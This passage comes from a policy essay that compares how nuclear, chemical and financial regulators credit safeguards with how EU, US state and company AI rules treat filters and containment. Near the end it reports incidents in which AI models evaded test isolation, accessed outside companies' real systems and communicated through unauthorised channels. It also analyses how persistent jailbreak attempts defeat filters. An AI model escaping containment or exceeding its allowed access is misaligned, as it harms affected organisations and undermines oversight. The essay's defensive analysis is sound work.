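The NRC treats the boundaries as approximate and reviews a change more closely the nearer its result is to a boundary. An owner can argue that a change belongs in a lower band, for example because the model leaves out some of its benefits. But an owner with permission to approve its own changes can't use that argument to approve a change whose result is above the limits, and has to take the case to the NRC.

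Other conditions make the bands harder to game. The NRC expects each decision to consider the cumulative effect of changes, so an owner can't hide an increase of 4.5 in a million by splitting it into five requests of 0.9 in a million each. An owner who combines several changes in one request also shouldn't offset added risk from fairly common events with improvements that help only in rare ones, such as earthquakes.

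### Limits on what good numbers can justify

Suppose a plant's total CDF is 0.9 in a million and the owner asks to do without the containment building. Even if every damaged core then caused an early release, LERF could rise by at most 0.9 in a million. That increase would fall in the middle band, and total LERF would be far below the limit, so the request would meet the numerical criteria for NRC consideration.

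The second principle rules this out. The NRC lists seven considerations under defense in depth, including maintaining several barriers against the release of radioactive material and preserving protection against common-cause failures and human errors. The owner can use the risk model to support the argument that the layers remain balanced, but not as the only basis for that argument.

The main reason is that a PRA can include only failures that someone has thought of. A containment building may help in an accident that nobody modelled, but the calculation gives it no credit for that. The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory have let owners drop every measure not needed for adequate protection. It chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

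The seven considerations also discourage owners from replacing equipment with procedures. If an owner proposes to give up a permanent pump and train workers to connect a portable one, the NRC may judge the reliance on training excessive even if the calculated risk is low. As a separate check on safety margins, the owner must show that the plant still meets the engineering codes and the limits in its accident analysis, such as the maximum cladding temperature, or justify revised limits that leave room for error.

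### How reviewers check a risk model

The plant owner, who benefits from a low core damage frequency (CDF), also builds the model that estimates it. The NRC sets out what it accepts in such models in *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (2020), which relies on a technical standard from two engineering societies, ASME and ANS. The societies have since issued a newer edition, *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024).

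The standard divides the model into technical elements, such as the choice of starting events and the estimation of human errors. For each element it sets quality levels, called capability categories, that rise with detail, realism and use of the plant's own data. The second category, current good practice, is enough for most applications. The model must also match the plant as built and operated, so an owner who replaces a pump or changes a procedure may have to update the model.

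A team of engineers who did not work on the model compares it with the standard and records any shortcomings, which the owner must resolve or explain. The reviewers usually come from other plants and consultancies. They know where such models go wrong, but their employers also benefit from PRA credit. NRC staff rely heavily on these reviews and focus on the parts of the model that affect the decision.

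The required quality of a risk assessment depends on how the plant owner uses the result. A change that clearly lowers risk may need little more than an engineering argument, while a change near a boundary needs a detailed model and tests of the model's main assumptions.

### Lighter treatment for less important equipment

Traditionally, safety-related equipment gets the same special treatment whether it is an important pump or a valve that hardly affects risk. In 2004, the NRC adopted an optional rule, 10 CFR 50.69, that also sorts equipment by its importance to safety. Under this rule, a plant's owner can drop most of the special treatment for a safety-related valve of low importance, including the nuclear quality assurance rules. The owner can then buy a replacement from an ordinary industrial supplier, but must still have reasonable confidence that it will work. The Vogtle plant in Georgia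 received the first approval under the rule in December 2014.

Analysts use two main measures of importance. The first is the share of the CDF that comes from accidents in which the component fails. The second is the factor by which the CDF would increase if the component never worked. In the industry's method, a component is a candidate for the important group if the first measure exceeds 0.5% or the second exceeds 2.

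Suppose the plant in the example has a total CDF of 30 in a million. Accidents in which the portable pump fails contribute 1.8 in a million, or 6%, so the pump is important on the first measure. It isn't important on the second, since losing it would raise the total to only 34.1 in a million, or 1.14 times as much, but meeting one measure is enough. Because the pump isn't safety-related, the owner would have to do more than before to make sure that it performs as well as the model assumes, so under this rule credit for one component can create duties for another.

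The owner also has to check how much risk would rise if lighter treatment made equipment less reliable. This is done by raising the failure rates of all the downgraded components together, typically by a factor of at least three, and comparing the increase in risk with the bands in Regulatory Guide 1.174. A haircut on collateral has a similar purpose. But the factor is a rule of thumb and doesn't come from long experience with equipment that has lost its special treatment.

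### Credit for portable equipment

After Fukushima, American nuclear plant owners asked to count their new portable pumps and generators in their risk models. Counting this equipment can make other changes easier to justify.

Suppose the owner in the example wants to take one cooling train out of service more often for maintenance, raising its chance of being unavailable from 1% to 3%. If the model leaves out the portable pump, the CDF rises by about 1.9 in a million, in the middle band. If the model includes the pump, the increase is 0.3 × 1.9, or about 0.6 in a million, in the lowest band. The owner can then do the maintenance while the plant is running, and doesn't need to buy new equipment to get permission.

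The difficulty in crediting portable equipment was estimating its failure rate. In 2017, NRC staff objected to using data from permanently installed equipment, which has fixed connections, sheltered surroundings and a longer record. Plant owners later pooled their test and maintenance records and found that failure rates were generally higher for portable equipment than for permanently installed equipment.

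Pooling test data was necessary because one plant's tests provide very little information. A pump that starts ten times without a failure could still have a failure chance of up to 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Even a large pool of tests on dry days doesn't show whether a tired crew could move the pump through debris. Analysts therefore must estimate human errors separately, from the time available, the procedures and the difficulty of the task. These estimates depend much more on judgement than estimates of mechanical failure do.

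### Smaller emergency planning zones

Authorities have to plan for evacuation and sheltering within about 10 miles of a large American reactor. In 2023, the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.160, which lets applicants for small modular reactors and other new designs justify a smaller zone. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, these requirements are risk-informed and depend on the consequences of an accident.

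The applicant estimates how much radiation people at different distances could receive, accounting for the likelihood and timing of accidents. The emergency planning zone must cover places where someone could receive more than 1 rem (roughly three years of natural background radiation) in the 96 hours after a release and where people would need prompt protection. A reactor with less fuel, accidents that develop more slowly, or better containment can therefore qualify for a smaller zone.

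In December 2019, before the rule, the NRC gave the Tennessee Valley Authority an early site permit for small reactors at Clinch River in Tennessee. It accepted a method for sizing the emergency planning zone and granted exemptions for either a two-mile zone or one that ended at the site boundary. A two-mile zone has 4% of the area of a ten-mile one, which makes planning much cheaper. The utility had not yet chosen a reactor, so a later application would have to show that the selected design met the conditions.

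The case for a smaller zone is strong if the reactor holds too little radioactive material to cause a high dose outside it. The case is weaker if the small dose depends on safety systems, because an emergency plan is meant for when those systems fail. Planners can still extend protective measures beyond the zone, but they would have to improvise more of them.

### Optimistic inputs and missing hazards

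PRA has been disputed from the start. The NRC published the first full study of reactor risk in 1975. Three years later, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the agency withdrew its support for the study's summary.

The accident at Three Mile Island two months later restored interest in the method. Small faults and human error had caused it, and the 1975 study had identified these as more important than the very large pipe breaks that regulation focused on. The study was therefore useful for ranking dangers, even though its totals were unreliable. The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of reactor regulation, links the accident to greater use of new tools for assessing accidents.

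David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 2000 that plant risk studies ignored ageing and wrongly assumed that plants met every safety requirement, that their designs contained no errors and that workers would make few serious mistakes. The NRC expects models to reflect the plant's actual condition and operating experience, which partly answers his criticism. But it concedes that analysts can't explicitly assess how the quality of an organisation affects risk.

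In late 2001, the NRC let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection for cracks by about six weeks, partly on the basis of a risk estimate. Workers who inspected the reactor the following spring found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Staff had missed or failed to act on signs of the leak for years.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the decision in 2004. It found that NRC staff had used guidance meant for licence changes and had not always followed it. The staff's risk estimate was too low, yet it still exceeded the levels the agency generally accepted. The numerical limits gave no protection because the NRC went ahead even though the estimate exceeded them.

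A model that omits hazards can also understate the total risk. For example, it might put the CDF from equipment failures at 40 in a million and leave out an earthquake risk of 80 in a million. The plant would appear to be below the limit of 100 in a million when its true total was 120. The NRC allows incomplete models if the owner can show that the missing hazards wouldn't change the decision. If they would, and the NRC has endorsed a standard for modelling them, the owner has to include them.

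Uncertainty about the inputs can raise the estimate itself. Suppose experts think that each train's failure chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but because the trains are identical, the true value is the same for both. The average chance that both fail independently is

(0.001² + 0.019²) / 2 = 0.00018,

almost twice the 0.0001 that comes from squaring the average. The NRC expects analysts to correct for this effect unless they can show that it is unimportant. It compares average results with the bands, so a plant can pass even though there is a real chance that its true risk is above the limit. To allow for this, the owner should test whether reasonable alternative assumptions would change the outcome.

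Supporters reply that deterministic rules don't avoid these uncertainties. According to the NRC, those rules contain implied judgements about probability, for example in the choice of accidents and the assumption of one failure. A PRA makes such judgements visible, so others can challenge them. This is a good reason to do a PRA, but it doesn't make the totals accurate.

Another common defence, that a comparison between two versions of a plant is more dependable than the total for either, is only partly true of the bands. If the reactor in the example loses normal cooling twice as often as assumed, the pump still cuts this accident's frequency by 70%, but the increase from removing it doubles to about 8.3 in a million. PRA is therefore better for deciding which safeguards matter most than for showing that a plant is just inside a numerical limit.

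### A larger role under Part 53

Part 53, the optional licensing rules that took effect on 29 April 2026, gives probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) a larger role. K&L Gates describes PRA as largely complementary under the older rules but central to equipment classification, emergency planning and security planning under the new ones. *Analysis requirements*, on eCFR, requires applicants to use a PRA, another systematic risk evaluation or a combination of the two, together with other accepted engineering analyses.

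Applicants must still analyse design-basis accidents and meet a dose limit of 25 rem near the site. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that other events include combinations of equipment failures, human errors and external hazards. For these events, applicants propose their own measures of risk and show that the design meets the associated targets. Core damage frequency (CDF) is a poor measure for some new designs, such as reactors whose fuel is already molten in normal use.

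A new equipment class covers items that the applicant doesn't need for design-basis accidents but relies on for defense in depth or to control other important risks. The portable pump could gain recognition in this class without full safety-related status. Part 53 also leaves out the general design criteria in Appendix A. For events beyond the design-basis accidents, an applicant doesn't have to assume a single failure, but can't rely only on one piece of equipment, one human action or one procedure. The reactor's inherent features, such as fuel that tolerates very high temperatures, can count towards meeting this requirement.

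Applicants could save considerable time and money. Jeremy Bowen, an NRC official quoted in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), expected approvals within 18 months and application costs to fall by at least half. A 2023 NRC draft estimated net savings for the industry and the agency of $54 million to $68 million for one applicant.

But the agency is still working out how to judge the models. In August 2026, it requested comments on *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide to the measures applicants may propose. The same month, the NRC reissued its guide to acceptable PRAs for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, again on a trial basis, because some technical issues needed testing on actual applications.

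New designs also have the least operating experience. Their developers have to estimate failure rates from data on other equipment, tests or expert judgement, while the owner of an old reactor can check assumed rates against decades of records. Part 53 therefore gives PRA the most weight where its inputs are hardest to check, which makes the remaining requirement for defense in depth more important.

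## How current AI rules and company policies treat safeguards

The main AI rules in Europe and the United States resemble Seveso III more than EPA's Program 1. A model's training compute or capabilities determine which duties apply, and good safeguards don't change that. The developer takes safeguards into account later, when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

### Rebutting the EU's presumption of systemic risk

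Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (as consolidated to July 2026), a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to have such capabilities, but the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model passes that threshold or when the developer learns that it will, which can be before training ends.

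Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". This wording leaves unclear whether safeguards count as such characteristics. A developer could claim that refusal training does, because it changes the model's weights.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject that argument. Safeguards that a developer has built or plans to build "are not suitable grounds" for taking a model out of the class, because the model still poses risks that someone has to keep assessing and reducing. The developer can use the same safeguards to meet its Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risks.

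Suppose two developers each train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The first shows that its model scores far below the leading models, which use about 30 times as much compute. The second has excellent filters and account checks, but its model matches the leaders because it was trained more efficiently. The first developer has a reasonable chance of leaving the class, while the second has almost none. The first must still prove its case with actual or forecast test results and meet all the duties of the class while the Commission decides.

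Because safeguards are excluded, a developer would have to argue that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk for some other reason, and it is hard to think of one that would succeed.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A developer who went to court could find some support in Article 52, which refers to the risks a model presents as well as its capabilities. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a filter leaves those capabilities in place, so the Commission seems to have the better argument.

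Filtering training data is a safeguard that is hard to classify. A developer can, for example, remove texts about dangerous pathogens so that the model never learns the subject. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists such filtering as a safety mitigation, but the Commission advises developers to describe how they selected their data as evidence of a model's capabilities. Filtering could therefore support a rebuttal, although a model trained this way may still match the leading models in every other area.

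If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the developer must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision. This is stronger than the check on a dike under Program 1, where the owner repeats an analysis that no regulator has accepted.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission then applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, test results and number of users. None of these criteria measures safeguards, though admitting only a few vetted customers would reduce the number of users.

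### Acceptable risk under the Code of Practice

The Code is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, though signing doesn't prove compliance. The safety and security chapter covers four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

For each of these risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It describes in advance the safeguards it would need at each tier. Evaluators then try to bring out the model's full abilities, with access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough engineering support to fix refusals that would make the model look less capable, so refusal training shouldn't put a model in a lower tier. A small gap remains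 because developers may also include a model's "propensities" in the definition of a tier, and a tendency to refuse could be one.

The developer next decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, then repeat the assessment. It may proceed only when it finds the risk acceptable. The credit for a safeguard is therefore permission to release a model that the developer would otherwise have to withhold.

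The developer must also include a safety margin in this decision. Samwald and colleagues name three things it must account for: changes in the sources of risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment; errors in the assessment; and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code gives no figure or formula.

Suppose tests show that one in 100 attempts to get help with a cyberattack succeeds despite the filter. A cautious developer might assume that attackers will soon find better jailbreaks and judge the risk as if five in 100 succeeded. Another might assume 1.2 in 100. Each has to justify its choice, but an official overseeing AI has no table to show that the second developer's margin is too small, whereas a bank supervisor can look up the haircut on a corporate bond.

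The Code is more specific about what the developer must report. For each risk, the developer must give the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model's abilities fully brought out. This is close to a comparison of residual and unmitigated risk.

The more a developer's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must also test it, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning. Similarly, NRC reviewers require a more detailed risk model for a change near a numerical limit.

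A developer must list the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold, and must update its report if one of them occurs. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, whereas a Seveso operator can go five years between reviews if nothing changes. The shorter interval makes sense because a new jailbreak can weaken a filter much faster than corrosion weakens a tank.

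### Relief for models similar to safe ones

Developers can skip some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model's design and safeguards well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The first of these requirements usually means that the reference is one of the developer's own models.

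For a given risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, including a difference in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

The developer then doesn't have to use outside evaluators for that risk before release, or give independent researchers access to the model to study that risk afterwards. If the new model meets the conditions for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates and the published summary of its report.

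A developer can lose this relief if the new model's safeguards are weaker, but a clearly more capable model doesn't qualify even if its safeguards are stronger. Suppose a company has fully assessed one model and then trains a second that is better at cyberattacks and has a much better filter. The second model fails the test because it is more capable, so the company still needs outside evaluators for cyberattacks. It might not need them for biological weapons if the second model is no better at biology.

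The weakest part of this arrangement is that it accepts models from before July 2025 as references even if they never went through the full assessment. The developer only needs to have no reasonable grounds for thinking them unsafe, and it may have none simply because nobody looked for evidence.

Relying on a reference model can also create a common-cause failure. If a developer compares six models with one reference that turns out to be unsafe, the case for relief fails for all six. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time to leave a model on the market with part of its assessment missing, although other parts of the Code require a faster response to evidence that a model's own risks have become unacceptable.

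### California and New York

California's law places its heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which are developers that exceed its threshold of 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Neither test has an exception for safeguards in the copy of the law published by AGORA. If two companies release the same kind of model and one has revenue of $600 million and the other $400 million, only the first must publish a safety framework, even if the second has no filters.

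The company's framework must describe its mitigations, how it defines dangerous capabilities, and how it reviews whether the mitigations are adequate before a release. The company has to follow only its own framework, so California lets it decide how much credit to give its safeguards. If the framework allows the company to release a dangerous model behind a single filter, doing so complies with the framework, and the law sets no minimum for how well the filter must work.

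The company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives some protection against companies claiming safeguards that don't exist, but little against companies sincerely overestimating the safeguards they have.

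In California, a developer can comply with a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own if state officials recognise the federal rule as at least equivalent. The developer gets this relief for meeting another regulator's requirement, not for having a safeguard.

California is unlikely to add safeguards to its designation soon. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Safeguards have none of these advantages, which are much the same as those Heim and Koessler see in compute.

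New York's RAISE Act now has the same triggers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) replaced the whole article.

New York's original bill would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Safeguards could have made a release legal, because a model that was unreasonably risky without a filter might have been acceptable with one. The amended law instead requires the developer to publish a framework that describes its mitigations in detail, much as California does. The amendment removed the one provision that would have required a court or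 regulator to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

New York's law remains stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The office in charge will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, so other staff there have experience judging whether a firm deserves credit for a safeguard.

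### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

The state laws rely on the companies' own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, compared eight developers with the Code and listed frameworks for five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework first gave credit for safeguards in a model's designation, and later in the requirement that followed from it. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated a model's risk after applying safeguards. It could release only models rated "medium" or lower, and continue developing only those rated "high" or lower. A model that was very good at cyberattacks could therefore have been rated "medium" because it had a good filter, much as a dike can move a chemical plant into Program 1.

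Version 2, from April 2025, bases the level on capability. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Safeguards no longer change the level, so OpenAI's staff and the public can see how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed.

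OpenAI applied this distinction to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It designated the model Critical for cyber capabilities and released it with the strongest cyber functions restricted. The restricted product alone might have received a lower rating. The designation also matters inside the company, because restrictions on customers don't protect against theft of the weights or misuse of the full model by an employee.

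Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also starts from capability. Under version 2.2, a model that reached a capability threshold needed a matching set of protections against misuse and theft. In version 3, which replaced it in February 2026, capability still sets the level of protection and release still depends on safeguards. However, Anthropic no longer promises to pause development over inadequate safeguards when it has no significant lead over its competitors.

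OpenAI's version 2 has a related exception that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The argument for such exceptions is that a careful company achieves little by stopping if a careless one continues. However, they make the required protection depend on what competitors do. A bank isn't allowed to use a smaller haircut just because its rivals accept worse collateral. If it were, haircuts would probably shrink across the industry.

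Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model with two levels of safeguards. A compute threshold treats them alike because both come from the same training. A capability rating should also treat them alike if evaluators remove the safeguards before testing.

The Code of Practice uses "model" in two senses. For risk assessment, it generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so Anthropic couldn't base its case only on the better-protected version. But when a developer compares models to claim the relief for similar ones, "model" means a single version. If the less protected version had passed the full assessment, the better-protected one could probably count as similarly safe. The less protected version couldn't qualify by comparison with the better-protected one,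 because its weaker safeguards would be a known difference that could increase the risk.

It seems sensible that the developer can get credit for adding a safeguard to a model that has already passed without it, but can't use a good result for the protected version to avoid examining the unprotected one.

### Comparison with the chemical rules

The table compares the designations in these rules with the two chemical regimes.

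| Rules | What sets the designation | Can safeguards lower it? | Who first judges the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III | Quantity of dangerous substances | No, apart from narrow exceptions | The authority, before a new site operates |
| EPA's Program 1 | Distance that a worst-case release could reach, and two other conditions | Yes, mainly passive ones | The owner |
| EU AI Act and Code | Compute and capability | No, under the Commission's guidelines | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |
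| California and New York | Compute and revenue | No | The developer, under its own framework |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Capability | No | The developer |

The European rules for AI look most like Seveso, but they give the authority less control before the hazard exists. Seveso authorities examine the safety report before a new site starts up, whereas an AI developer who follows the Code has until the day of release to give the AI Office its report. The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if it submits a short interim report and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. The Commission can still act afterwards, but if the developer has published the weights by then, nobody can recall every copy.

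A fixed designation is also less useful without the regular inspections that chemical sites get. In California and New York, it mainly means that the developer must keep publishing and reporting. A filter could get worse for months without any official testing it, as long as it caused no reportable incident and the developer made no misleading claims.

The case for something like Program 1 is that it could spare a developer with excellent safeguards paperwork that adds little to safety. The Code partly does this already, because the scrutiny and the detail of the reports should be proportionate to the risk. A developer with better safeguards may therefore have less to do within the class, although the Code doesn't specify how much less.

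None of the AI rules in the table has a numerical haircut or a credit cap. The Code's safety margin serves some of the same purpose as a haircut, but the developer chooses its size. The Code also sets no limit on how far a developer may rely on a single filter, provided the developer tests it thoroughly enough. An applicant for a reactor licence couldn't rely on a single layer like this, however well that layer performed in tests.

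## How AI safeguards differ from physical and financial ones

Bank, chemical and nuclear regulators have long experience of how collateral, dikes and pumps behave. There are seven reasons to doubt that their methods would work for AI safeguards. Existing practice partly answers most of these doubts, often through the programmes that protect nuclear and chemical sites against deliberate attack.

### Attackers who look for the weak point

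A pipe breaks where it is weak, but someone who wants to misuse a model searches for a weakness and keeps using it. Suppose a filter misses 1% of one kind of harmful request and 20% of another. If the two kinds arrived equally often, the filter would miss 10.5% on average. But anyone who tries both will switch to the second kind, and the filter will then miss 20% of their requests.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a person who makes 1,000 of them has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A PFD of 0.001 would be very good for a shut-off valve, but a filter with the same PFD could let through most attackers who persist.

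Banks also exploit capital rules deliberately. According to AIG, its European customers bought swaps for the capital relief and cared little about the protection. But nobody in that case was trying to break the safeguard itself. The example gives reason to expect that AI developers will look for the cheapest safeguard that earns credit, but it is less useful for dealing with outside attackers.

Nuclear security is a better precedent. The owner of an American reactor must be able to defend it against the attackers described in an official "design-basis threat". The regulation, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained people who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. According to the NRC, the definition dates from 1979, and a revision after the September 2001 attacks added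 provisions on suicide attacks and several coordinated groups.

With such a definition, a regulator can judge a defence without estimating how likely an attack is. The plant has to withstand the specified attackers, just as it has to withstand a specified pipe break. A definition for AI could specify how skilled the attackers are, how much time they have and how many attempts they can make.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

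The NRC checks these defences with mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, at each plant every three years. Inspectors spend a week at the site studying its defences. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force carries out the attack in a second week, using simulated weapons. The attackers try to reach a set of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

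In 2025, the guards failed in two of 33 exercises, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. In another, they stopped the attackers only after part of the equipment had been "destroyed". The failure rate was about 6%, but with so few exercises, the true rate could plausibly be from less than 1% to about 20%.

Mock attacks are more useful for finding particular weaknesses. In a background paper for the commissioners, NRC staff wrote that the exercises still reveal problems that inspectors can't readily see in a plant's security plans. However, an operator that fails faces only minor consequences. All eight failures from 2018 to 2025 led to findings of very low significance, the lowest grade, which need no further regulatory action once the operator corrects the problem.

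The attackers aren't fully independent either. The industry's trade association manages one mock adversary force, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee both, and until now the NRC has written the scenarios with little input from operators.

The industry asked the NRC in 2025 to stop leading the exercises. In April 2026, the commissioners gave operators a larger role in writing scenarios (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC is to observe one exercise that the operator runs. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) quotes NRC official Jeremy Groom, who argues that operators "know their facilities better than we do" and will make the scenarios more realistic. Operators probably will, but they also know which scenarios their guards would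 pass. AI developers likewise know which tests their own filters would pass, and they have the same conflict of interest.

NRC staff also plan to limit how many features of the design-basis threat one exercise can combine. This would make results easier to compare between plants, although real attackers would not be bound by the limit.

Attackers at a reactor risk their lives and are unlikely to get a second chance, whereas someone attacking an AI filter can practise at home for weeks, at almost no risk, and then publish what worked. A mock attack on a filter therefore has to allow far more attempts than one on a plant, and a passing result is out of date as soon as someone outside finds a new method.

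### Chemical sites sorted by the risk of attack

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a former US programme, are a closer comparison for AI misuse than EPA's accident rules because they sorted sites by the risk of deliberate attack. The Department of Homeland Security began assigning sites to tiers in 2007, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, later ran the programme. A site with more than a threshold amount of any of 322 chemicals had to complete an online survey. CISA then calculated a score, which McClure and Easton (2022), in *CFATS Risk Tiering*, give as

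risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the relative likelihood that someone attacks, vulnerability is the relative likelihood that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the number of people who could die. Two sites equally likely to be attacked would get the same score if an attack on one could kill twice as many people but was half as likely to succeed. High-scoring sites went into one of four tiers and needed a security plan, while the rest had no duties beyond reporting.

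EPA's worst case is the loss of the largest single vessel, because two vessels seldom fail together by accident. Attackers can place explosives on several vessels, so CISA counted all the toxic chemical within a radius of 170 feet (52 metres). The water treatment plant with two one-ton chlorine cylinders side by side would count one for EPA and both for CISA. An assessment of AI filters would similarly need to allow for several failing together, since an attacker can target more than one in a single request.

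Few safeguards could lower a site's tier. The vulnerability factors in CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* are features of the site or its containers, such as underground storage and containers too large to carry away easily. Guards, fences and cameras aren't on the published list, although much of the method is secret. They belonged in the security plan, which had to meet up to 18 performance standards. Before a revision in 2016, the programme gave no credit even for a dike around a tank (Chemical Facility Security News, 2015). This makes sense if attackers can blow up the dike along with the tank.

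For AI, the closest equivalent to underground storage is removing a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. Filters and account checks are more like guards. Under a rule modelled on CFATS, removing the data could lower a model's designation, while filters would count only towards meeting the requirements of its class.

CFATS also shows how such a scheme can go wrong. The Government Accountability Office's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) repeats a 2015 finding that the department relied on unverified data from the sites when it assessed toxic releases. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported a danger distance of 0.9 miles, but the auditors calculated at least 2.4. According to Chemical Facility Security News, the site probably counted only its largest tank, as EPA's rules require, and not its whole stock. A developer that has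 to report to several AI regulators could likewise follow one regulator's rules in a report to another.

By February 2018, the department had assessed 29,195 sites with its revised method and put 3,500 of them, or 12%, in the high-risk group. But GAO found that the department did not evaluate how much its inspections had reduced vulnerability. When the law came up for renewal in 2023, some members of Congress questioned the programme's effectiveness, costs and overlap with other rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*. Congress let the law expire that July, which released about 3,300 high-risk sites from its requirements. Better evidence of reduced vulnerability would have made the programme easier to defend.

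The formula can overstate the public benefit of a safeguard because attackers choose their targets. If one site hires more guards, attackers may pick a less protected site nearby, so a fall in vulnerability at the first site can raise the threat at the second. The same could happen with AI if people who can't get past one developer's filters turn to another developer's model. The first developer has still reduced the risk from its own model, but the total risk to the public falls by less.

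### Models that act against their containment

An AI model that can use software tools may get around the controls meant to contain it, which no tank or reactor does. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of several models in an environment that should have isolated them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models circumvented those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also communicated through unauthorised channels, so a test of one model working alone could have missed part of the danger.

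The incident led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment run by another company. In each case the model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes this to misconfigured test environments. These cases are weaker evidence that a model will defeat its containment, because part of the containment was missing. But they do show that a developer can't assume a model will stop when a barrier is absent.

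The best reply again comes from nuclear security, where the design-basis threat includes insiders who know the plant and may disable alarms or let attackers in. Plant owners therefore screen staff and limit what any one person can access. An AI developer could likewise treat the model as a possible insider threat and count only controls that would work without the model's cooperation.

This precedent covers only part of the problem. Plant operators rarely have to plan for every employee turning against them on the same day, but copies of one model are likely to share the same faults, so they could all fail together. AI also carries what banks call wrong-way risk, because a more capable model can do more damage and is better at getting past the controls. Credit based on a containment test of last year's model may therefore be too high for the same controls around this year's model.

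### Filters that cover only some routes

A filter does not protect against a thief who runs a copy of the model's weights on other computers, or a staff member who uses the model without the filter.

Suppose a filter lets through 1% of the harm that customers could otherwise cause, and there is a 5% chance in a year that someone steals the weights and causes all of it. The share of harm that remains is

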